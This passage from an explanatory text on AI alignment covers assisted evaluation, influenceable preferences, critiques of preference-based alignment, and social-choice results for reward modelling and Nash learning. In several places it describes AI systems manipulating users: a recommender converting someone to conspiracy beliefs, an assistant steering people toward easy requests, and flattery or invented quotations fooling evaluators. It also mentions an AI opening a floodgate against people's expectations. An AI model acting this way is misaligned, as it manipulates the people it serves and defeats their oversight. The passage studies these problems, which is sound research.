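Developers can respond by giving evaluators better tools. In *critique*, a second model points out flaws in the first model's answer. In *debate*, two models argue for opposite answers in front of a human judge. *Decomposition* splits a task into parts small enough for a person to check.

Akbir Khan and colleagues tested debate in 2024 on the same set of reading questions that Wen and colleagues used. Human judges who couldn't read the passage chose the right answer 88% of the time after a debate between models that could, compared with 60% without any help. Wen's evaluators had the passage but heard an argument for only one side, and many accepted wrong answers. The two set-ups differ too much for a direct comparison, but an opponent who can expose an invented quotation seems to help judges a lot. In the same year, Nat McAleese and colleagues at OpenAI trained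 a model to criticise code. Reviewers preferred its critiques to human ones in 63% of cases with naturally occurring bugs. The model also reported bugs that didn't exist, though people working with it reported fewer of these than it did alone.

Wen and colleagues caution that few studies of assisted evaluation test it on subtle, misleading errors, the kind that training against human judges produces. Christiano expects better graders to help for the next few generations of models. In the interview *Paul Christiano* (Patel, 2026), he gives no single current approach better than even odds of letting people control a superintelligence.

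Help with evaluation brings people's approval closer to what they would approve if informed. A good critic would find the error in the shopkeeper's application. But it wouldn't settle whether the assistant should follow her interest or her values, and it might influence which she favours.

### Preferences that the system can change

A ranking of policies belongs to a particular person, and that person may change. In *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024) imagine Alice, who asks her assistant to help her eat well and to refuse any later request for unhealthy food. Later she tells it to forget that and order her a burger, and the assistant can't satisfy both her earlier and her later wishes.

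The choice is harder when the system causes the change. In another of their examples, a recommender system can show Bob conspiracy theories or leave him alone. Bob would hate the first exposure and rate it −100, but it would turn him into a believer, and he would rate each later one +100. If leaving him alone counts as 0, three exposures add up to −100 + 100 + 100 = 100. A system that maximizes the sum of Bob's ratings as he gives them will therefore convert him, although he would have objected beforehand. Carroll and colleagues argue that recommender systems trained on clicks have a similar objective.

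Carroll and colleagues compare eight answers to the question of whose judgement should count:

| Whose judgement counts | What can go wrong |
|---|---|
| The person at each moment, as they are then | The system gains by making people easier to please |
| The person at the end | Any influence is fine if it leaves them satisfied |
| The person at the start | Their first views become fixed, even if they would have outgrown them |
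| The person as they would have developed without the system | The system can't help them develop further, and may still influence them badly |
| The person at each moment, with all influence forbidden | The system may be able to do almost nothing |
| The person now, looking only one step ahead | Clickbait wins, because the loss of trust comes later |
| One version of the person, chosen as correct | Somebody has to choose it |
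| Every possible version, none of whom may be worse off than if the system did nothing | Doing nothing may be the only option left |

A system that uses a person's initial judgement can still change that person, even though it has nothing to gain from making them easier to please. Carroll and colleagues adapt a case from the philosopher Derek Parfit about a man whose greatest ambition is to be a poet, but who would hate living as one. A system that serves his initial ambition pushes him into that life and keeps him there.

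Standard training on human comparisons resembles the second row, because evaluators judge an answer after it has influenced them. Flattery and false confidence can then earn a good rating.

We can't determine which row is right from the formal description of a problem. Suppose we replace the conspiracy theories with reading lessons for a reluctant child, who hates the first lesson and loves the later ones. The numbers can stay the same, but most people would now want the system to go ahead. If we added Bob's state of mind to the state of the environment, a reward could express any of the eight answers, but the designer would still have to pick one.

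Carroll and colleagues doubt that any definition of the best behaviour will cover all such cases. They find some hope in people's ability to help friends and children in acceptable ways without a theory of whose preferences count.

### Preferences as the wrong target

*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, by Tan Zhi-Xuan and colleagues, argues that preferences are the wrong foundation for alignment. It attributes four theses to what it calls the *preferentist* approach and rejects all four.

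The first thesis is that people roughly maximise the satisfaction of their preferences, and that a reward or utility function can represent those preferences. The paper objects that preference is a *thin* concept, which conveys only that one option is better than another. Values such as honesty, helpfulness and health are *thick* concepts, which both describe and evaluate. On this account, people form a preference only after assessing their options under several thick concepts and weighing the results against one another where they can.

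People can make the same choices for different reasons, and those reasons matter when circumstances change. Suppose two travellers always take the train instead of flying, one to reduce emissions and the other out of fear of flying. If an airline introduces a zero-emission aircraft, the first traveller may switch but the second won't. A system could predict this only if it knew their reasons, because their past choices are identical.

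*Full-Stack Alignment* (2025) makes the related criticism that preferences mix values with other signals. To filter out distorted preferences, such as those produced by addiction, designers need a standard from outside the preferences themselves. *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment* (2026) also criticises the training data, because many comparisons ask people to choose the less absurd of two unrealistic replies.

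More comparisons can reveal differences in people's reasons, but only the differences that someone thinks to ask about. For example, asking both travellers about a zero-emission aircraft would show that their reasons differ. A system that acts in many settings will encounter situations that nobody asked about.

The second thesis is that a rational agent maximises expected utility, so AI systems should too. The usual defence is that an agent with gaps in its preferences could be led through a series of trades that leaves it worse off. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* argues that the agent can avoid this by never accepting something worse than an option it has already turned down. Expected utility theory also does not specify which preferences are acceptable, so a government could maximise expected utility whether it cared only about equality or only about efficiency.

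The paper also describes a danger in systems that rank everything. Suppose an assistant gets a score in each conversation and maximises the total. If easy requests score higher, it can raise its total by persuading users to ask for easy things. The paper proposes building assistants that have preferences within each task but none between tasks, so that they have no reason to steer people from one task to another. According to the paper, nobody yet knows how to do this at scale.

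According to the third thesis, aligning a system with one person means satisfying that person's preferences. The paper's alternative is to align a system with the norms suited to its social role. For a general assistant, those norms are the ideal of a good assistant. Such an assistant doesn't presume to know what people want. It leaves hard choices to them, gives their values priority over their momentary requests, and refuses to harm others on their behalf. The fourth thesis extends preference satisfaction to many people, whose conflicts make the problem harder.

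The paper argues that current training already relies on role norms to some extent. Developers usually ask evaluators which answer is more helpful, harmless or truthful, not which one they would enjoy more. The comparisons are then evidence about those standards, and a flattering answer that wins a comparison can still be a mistake by them.

This gives developers a reason to correct their evaluators, but not a way to do it. An evaluator who misses an invented statistic will miss it whether asked which answer they prefer or which is more accurate. Norms help developers choose a target, but developers still need assisted evaluation to find out whether a system has met it.

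### Norms written as a ranking

Someone who favours rankings over policies can accept most of this criticism, because the definition of a policy ordering doesn't require it to come from anyone's momentary preferences. For example, a hospital's rule that an assistant must never disclose a patient's records without consent can become a ranking that puts every policy that might disclose them this way below every policy that never would. A ranking can also come from reflective judgement, by ordering policies as people would after learning the facts and thinking them through. And since policy orderings can express whatever any other notation for objectives can, they should be able to express a norm that classes some behaviour as better or worse.

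This defence seems right but incomplete. The critique is much stronger against preferences as the source of a ranking than against rankings as a format. But expressing norms as rankings has drawbacks. For example, a complete ranking, unlike a partial ordering, leaves no room for goods that people think can't be compared.

A ranking of policies also leaves out the reasons behind it. Suppose one hospital forbids disclosing patient records to protect privacy, and another forbids it only because the law does. While the law stays the same, both hospitals rank policies the same way. If a new law permits disclosure, the first hospital will still want the records kept private and the second will no longer mind, but their shared ranking doesn't cover the new situation.

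Finally, the defence gives up much of the appeal of preferences, which was that developers could collect them without first deciding what is right. Somebody must settle the norm before writing the hospital's ranking, and must decide what counts as thinking things through before writing the reflective one. Patients and doctors can also read, argue about and amend a one-sentence rule about medical records, which they can't do with an ordering of a million policies.

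## Combining the rankings of many people

An assistant with millions of users has to act on many rankings at once. Even if each user has a clear ranking, the group as a whole may not have one. Suppose an assistant can answer a question in three ways, A, B and C, and its users fall into three equal groups:

| Group | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | B | C |
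| 2 | B | C | A |
| 3 | C | A | B |

A majority's preferences can be intransitive even when every user's ranking is transitive. For example, two thirds of users might prefer A to B, two thirds B to C, and two thirds C to A. The Marquis de Condorcet described such *majority cycles* in 1785. No reward can represent a majority cycle, because A would need a higher score than B, B than C, and C than A.

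### Arrow and Harsanyi

Replacing majority voting with another rule doesn't remove the difficulty. In 1951, the economist Kenneth Arrow studied rules that turn any set of individual rankings of three or more options into a complete, transitive group ranking. He required that the group prefer A to B whenever everyone does, and that the group's ranking of A and B depend only on how each person ranks those two. Arrow proved that any such rule that meets both conditions makes one person a dictator, whose strict preferences always become the group's.

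The condition about C, which economists call independence of irrelevant alternatives, is the most open to dispute. Someone who ranks B directly above A may barely care which they get. If they put ten other options between B and A, they probably care more, but Arrow's condition forbids using that evidence.

The economist John Harsanyi reached a more positive result in 1955 by using strength of preference. Suppose that the members' and the group's preferences over lotteries all satisfy the von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms, and that the group is indifferent between two lotteries whenever every member is. Harsanyi proved that the group's utility must then be a weighted sum of the members' utilities, plus a constant. The theorem doesn't specify what the weights should be. Doubling every number on Ann's utility scale leaves her preferences unchanged but doubles her influence, unless someone halves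 her weight.

*Consistent Aggregation of Objectives with Diverse Time Preferences Requires Non-Markovian Rewards* points out that Harsanyi assumes everyone uses the same probabilities. This is his most disputable assumption. Suppose Ann is 75% sure that it will rain tomorrow, and Ben is 75% sure that it won't. If they bet on it, and the winner gains 1 unit of utility while the loser loses 1, each expects to gain 0.5, so both want the bet. But their gains and losses add up to 0 whatever the weather, so a group that weights them equally is indifferent. The paper suggests that we could evaluate everyone's preferences with a single set of probabilities, such as the AI's own. The value-learning AI used its own probabilities when it opened the floodgate against people's expectations, and Demski thought that was wrong.

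### People who discount the future differently

Harsanyi's weighted sum causes a further problem when people discount the future at different rates. The same paper gives an example of one person torn between work and play, which also works for two people. Ann and Ben share a robot that spends each day either playing music for Ann or repairing Ben's house. Ann gets a reward of 0.5 for each day of music and has a daily discount of 0.5. Ben gets 0.3 for each day of repairs and has a discount of 0.9. If their values count equally, four possible plans compare as follows:

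| Plan | Ann | Ben | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Music every day | 1.00 | 0 | 1.00 |
| Repairs every day | 0 | 3.00 | 3.00 |
| One day of music, then repairs | 0.50 | 2.70 | 3.20 |
| Two days of music, then repairs | 0.75 | 2.43 | 3.18 |

The best plan is one day of music followed by repairs. But if the robot adds up the values again the next morning, another day of music looks best. So the robot puts off the repairs every day and ends up following the worst plan in the table.

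Ann and Ben each have a Markov reward, but no single Markov reward ranks the best plan, one day of music followed by repairs, first. That plan beats repairs every day only if music is worth more than repairs, and it beats music every day only if repairs are worth more than music, so it can't beat both. The paper proves more generally that if people's discounts can differ, no Markov reward can always combine their preferences in a way that satisfies the rationality axioms, stays consistent over time and is indifferent whenever everyone is. If everyone has the same discount, a weighted sum of their rewards works.

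To stay consistent, the robot can store one extra number per person, their current weight, and multiply it by that person's discount each day. On the second morning, Ann's weight is 0.5 and Ben's is 0.9. Another day of music is then worth (0.5 × 0.5) + (0.9 × 2.7), or 2.68, and starting the repairs is worth 0.9 × 3, or 2.70, so the robot keeps to the plan. But after ten days Ann's weight is less than 0.3% of Ben's, so she has almost no say in what the robot does. The paper proposes a compromise that moves the weights part of the way back towards their starting values at every step, which gives up some consistency.

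### What reward modelling does with disagreement

Developers who train on human comparisons usually pool everyone's choices and fit one reward with the Bradley–Terry formula. In *Distributional Preference Learning*, Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) prove that when there is *hidden context*, the learned reward ranks answers by a voting rule called *Borda count*. Hidden context is anything that influences people's choices but isn't an input to the reward model, such as who is choosing. An answer's Borda score is the sum of the shares of people who prefer it to each other answer. The proof assumes unlimited comparisons of random pairs and a reward model that can give any answer any score.

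Suppose 60% of people rank the answers A, B, C and the other 40% rank them B, C, A.

| Answer | Share against A | Share against B | Share against C | Borda score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | – | 0.6 | 0.6 | 1.2 |
| B | 0.4 | – | 1.0 | 1.4 |
| C | 0.4 | 0 | – | 0.4 |

A beats both B and C with 60% of the vote, but B has the highest Borda score. The best-fitting rewards are 0 for A, about 0.31 for B and about −1.24 for C. These rewards imply that 42% of people prefer A to B, but 60% do.

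*AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026), a survey of this research, gives a short proof that the rewards put the answers in the same order as their Borda scores. At the best fit, the model's predicted shares for each answer add up to its actual Borda score, since otherwise changing that answer's reward would improve the fit. An answer with a higher reward also has a higher predicted total, and therefore a higher Borda score.

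B may well be the better choice here, since everyone ranks it first or second, while 40% of people rank A last. But Borda count can also favour an option that most people slightly prefer over one that matters much more to a minority. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a college admissions assistant whose users mostly come from high-income families and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, an American aid programme for low-income students. Suppose including the information lowers utility by 1 unit for 80% of users and raises it by 20 units for the other 20%. Average utility rises by 3.2, but 80% of comparisons go against including it, so training teaches the assistant to leave it out. The researchers prove that the learned ranking matches average utility if disagreement acts like random noise with the same distribution for every answer. That condition fails for the Pell Grant because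 the disagreement depends on income and is about one kind of content.

Borda count also gives people a reason to misreport their preferences. If the 60% pretended to prefer C to B, B's score would fall to 0.8 and C's would rise to 1.0, so A would win with 1.2.

Preprocessing the votes can also change which answer wins. Halpern and colleagues report that many developers treat disagreement as noise and replace the votes on each pair with the majority's choice before fitting. The reward then ranks answers by how many pairings they win, which puts A first.

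Siththaranjan and colleagues suggest detecting disagreement by having the reward model predict a range of scores for each answer. They tried this on a dataset in which some comparisons were about helpfulness and others about harmlessness, with no labels to show which was which. They then tested the model on *jailbreaks*, prompts meant to trick a chatbot into giving a harmful answer. An ordinary reward model scored the harmful answer above a safe one for 25% of these prompts. Judging each answer by the bottom of its range cut that to 13%, while accuracy on helpfulness fell only from 68% to 66%.

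### Copies of an answer

In the example with the 60% and the 40%, C could be a copy of B with a typo, since everyone ranks it just below B. Without C, A beats B by 60 to 40 and gets the higher reward. Adding C puts B first, although nobody has changed their mind about A and B. This violates Arrow's condition about irrelevant alternatives. The 40% put C between B and A because it is nearly the same as B, so C's position isn't evidence of how strongly they prefer B to A, and the usual justification for violating the condition doesn't apply.

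Near-copies are common in training data because a language model often gives the same answer in slightly different words. In *Clone-Robust AI Alignment*, Procaccia, Schiffer and Zhang (2025) prove that adding a near-copy can substantially change the rewards that the standard method learns. They propose giving each answer a weight that reflects how much of the space of possible answers lies closest to it, so a dozen paraphrases share roughly the weight of a single answer. They prove that adding a sufficiently close copy then has almost no effect on the rewards. As Halpern and colleagues point out, somebody still has to choose the measure of closeness. "Take this with alcohol" and "don't take this with alcohol" differ by one word, but treating them as copies would be dangerous.

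### Scores that depend on one another

The Borda result assumes that the reward model can score each answer independently. Real reward models calculate every score from the same parameters, so changing one score changes others. Halpern and colleagues describe a theorem by Luise Ge and colleagues showing that a reward calculated as a weighted sum of fixed features can rank answer A below answer B even if every person prefers A.

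As an extreme example, suppose a reward model's only input is an answer's length. Everyone ranks a 400-word answer first, a 300-word answer second, a careful 100-word answer third and a careless 110-word answer last. People prefer the longer answer in five of the six pairs, so the best-fitting model rewards length and scores the careless answer above the careful one. Real reward models use much richer features, but later research extended the theorem to some richer models.

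### How much comparisons leave out

Suppose 70% of people choose A over B, and people sometimes err at the rate given by the Bradley–Terry model. Everyone might value A 0.85 units more than B, or 90% might value A 1.25 units more while 10% value B 20 units more. Both populations would produce this 70% split, but A is better on average in the first and B in the second. More data of the same kind can't distinguish them. Procaccia and colleagues prove that even with two people and two answers, no algorithm can always recover the average reward.

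Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, measure how much average utility can be lost this way. They give each person a utility between 0 and 1 for every answer and assume that people choose by the Bradley–Terry formula, where β sets how reliably they pick what they prefer. At a β of 5, someone who values one answer at 1 and another at 0 picks the first 99.3% of the time. A method's *distortion* is the best achievable average utility divided by the average utility the method achieves, in the population where that ratio is largest.

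If each person makes only one comparison, every method has a distortion of at least about β/2. So when β is 5, some population gets at most about 40% of the average utility it could have had. For large β, the standard method's distortion is at least about β. If the policy must also stay near a reference policy, the distortion can grow exponentially with β. These are worst cases and don't describe a typical group of users. The guarantee gets worse as people choose more reliably, because people who make fewer errors reveal less about how strong their preferences are.

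If a population splits 50–50 between A and B, everyone may be indifferent, or half may strongly prefer A and half B. One answer per person isn't enough to tell these cases apart. Asking each person twice can help, because indifferent people will often switch their answer and people with strong preferences almost never will. Halpern and colleagues cite results showing that, under certain conditions, two comparisons per person are enough to identify the whole mix of preferences.

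### Nash learning

Munos, Valko and colleagues (2023), in *Nash Learning from Human Feedback*, do without a scalar reward. They train a preference model that takes two answers and predicts what share of people prefer the first. One policy beats another if people prefer its answers more than half the time. Training then looks for the policy π that does best against its strongest rival π′:

max over π of min over π′ of P(π preferred to π′).

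This makes training a game between two policies, and the solution is a *Nash equilibrium*, in which neither player can do better by changing its policy alone.

In the majority cycle, a policy that always gives A loses to one that always gives C, because two thirds of people prefer C to A. The equilibrium policy gives each answer one third of the time. Against a rival that always gives A, it ties when it gives A, wins with one third of people when it gives B, and wins with two thirds when it gives C. Its overall win rate is therefore (1/2 + 1/3 + 2/3)/3 = 1/2. The win rate is the same against a rival that always gives B or always gives C, so no rival can beat it.

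Nash learning compares policies directly, but it doesn't produce an ordering of them because the comparisons can form a cycle. For example, "always A" can beat "always B", "always B" can beat "always C", and "always C" can beat "always A". The method finds a policy that no other policy beats and leaves the rest unranked.

The equilibrium policy wins at least half the time against any other policy. Gölz and colleagues prove that its distortion is about β/2, the lowest possible with one comparison per person, and that this remains true when the policy must stay near a reference. Munos and colleagues prove that the equilibrium is unique when there is a penalty for moving away from the reference policy, and they give an algorithm that converges to it in a simplified setting.

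Nash learning is also less sensitive to small changes in the population. If the three groups in the cycle make up 34%, 33% and 33% of users, A has a slightly higher Borda score than B and C, and a policy trained hard enough on the reward always gives A. If the second group has the 34% instead, the policy always gives B. Nash learning gives A, B and C 34%, 32% and 34% of the time in the first case, and similar shares in the second.

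In a summarisation test, a language model used as the judge chose the best Nash policy's summaries over a standard policy's about 60% of the time. Munos and colleagues don't treat this as proof that their method is better, because the two policies relied on different learned models.

One drawback is that Nash learning may choose answers by lottery. Two people who ask the same question can get different answers, and so can one person who asks twice. That may be fair for choosing between three styles of poem, but few patients would want it for medical advice. Nash learning also uses no lottery when one answer beats every other by a majority, so in the example with the 60% and the 40%, it always gives A, which 40% of people rank last. Exact copies of an answer don't affect the lottery, but Halpern and colleagues note that near-copies can, however close they are.

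Koriyama and Liang (2026), in *A Markov Chain Approach to Preference Alignment*, criticise Nash learning as pessimistic because it optimises against a worst-case opponent that the model may never face. In their alternative, the system starts with one answer and repeatedly replaces it with another, favouring answers that people prefer to the current one. The policy gives each answer as often as it appears in this process in the long run. If the reference policy gives the three answers equally often, this also produces one third each in the majority cycle. When people's preferences nearly fit a single reward, the policy is close to the one Nash learning finds.

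### Letting each user choose

The system could also offer several answers and let each user pick one. Cai and Zheng (2026), in *Asymptotic Universal Alignment*, count k answers as a win over a rival's single answer if the user likes at least one of them as much as the rival's or more. They prove that some policy, sampled k times, wins at least k/(k + 1) of the time against any rival, and that no method can guarantee more in general. The guarantee is 50% for one answer, 67% for two and 90% for nine.

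Sampling a Nash policy several times doesn't achieve this. In the 60/40 example, the policy gives A every time, so 40% of users still prefer a rival that offers B, however many samples they see. Cai and Zheng replace the two-player game with one for k + 1 players, each trying to give an answer that the user prefers to all the others. This rewards a policy for covering preferences that the other answers miss.

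With two answers per user, the equilibrium policy in this example gives A about 55% of the time and B about 45%. A rival that always gives A wins only if the user is among the 60% who prefer A and both of the policy's answers are B, which happens about 12% of the time. A rival that always gives B also wins about 12% of the time.

Cai and Zheng prove that such an equilibrium always exists, but there is no general guarantee that training will find it when there is more than one answer. The scheme also assumes that users pick well, but they may pick a flattering answer or a wrong but convincing one, as Wen's evaluators often did. And it works only when the decision can differ from user to user. A town can't open its floodgate for some residents and keep it shut for others, so it still needs a rule for combining their rankings.
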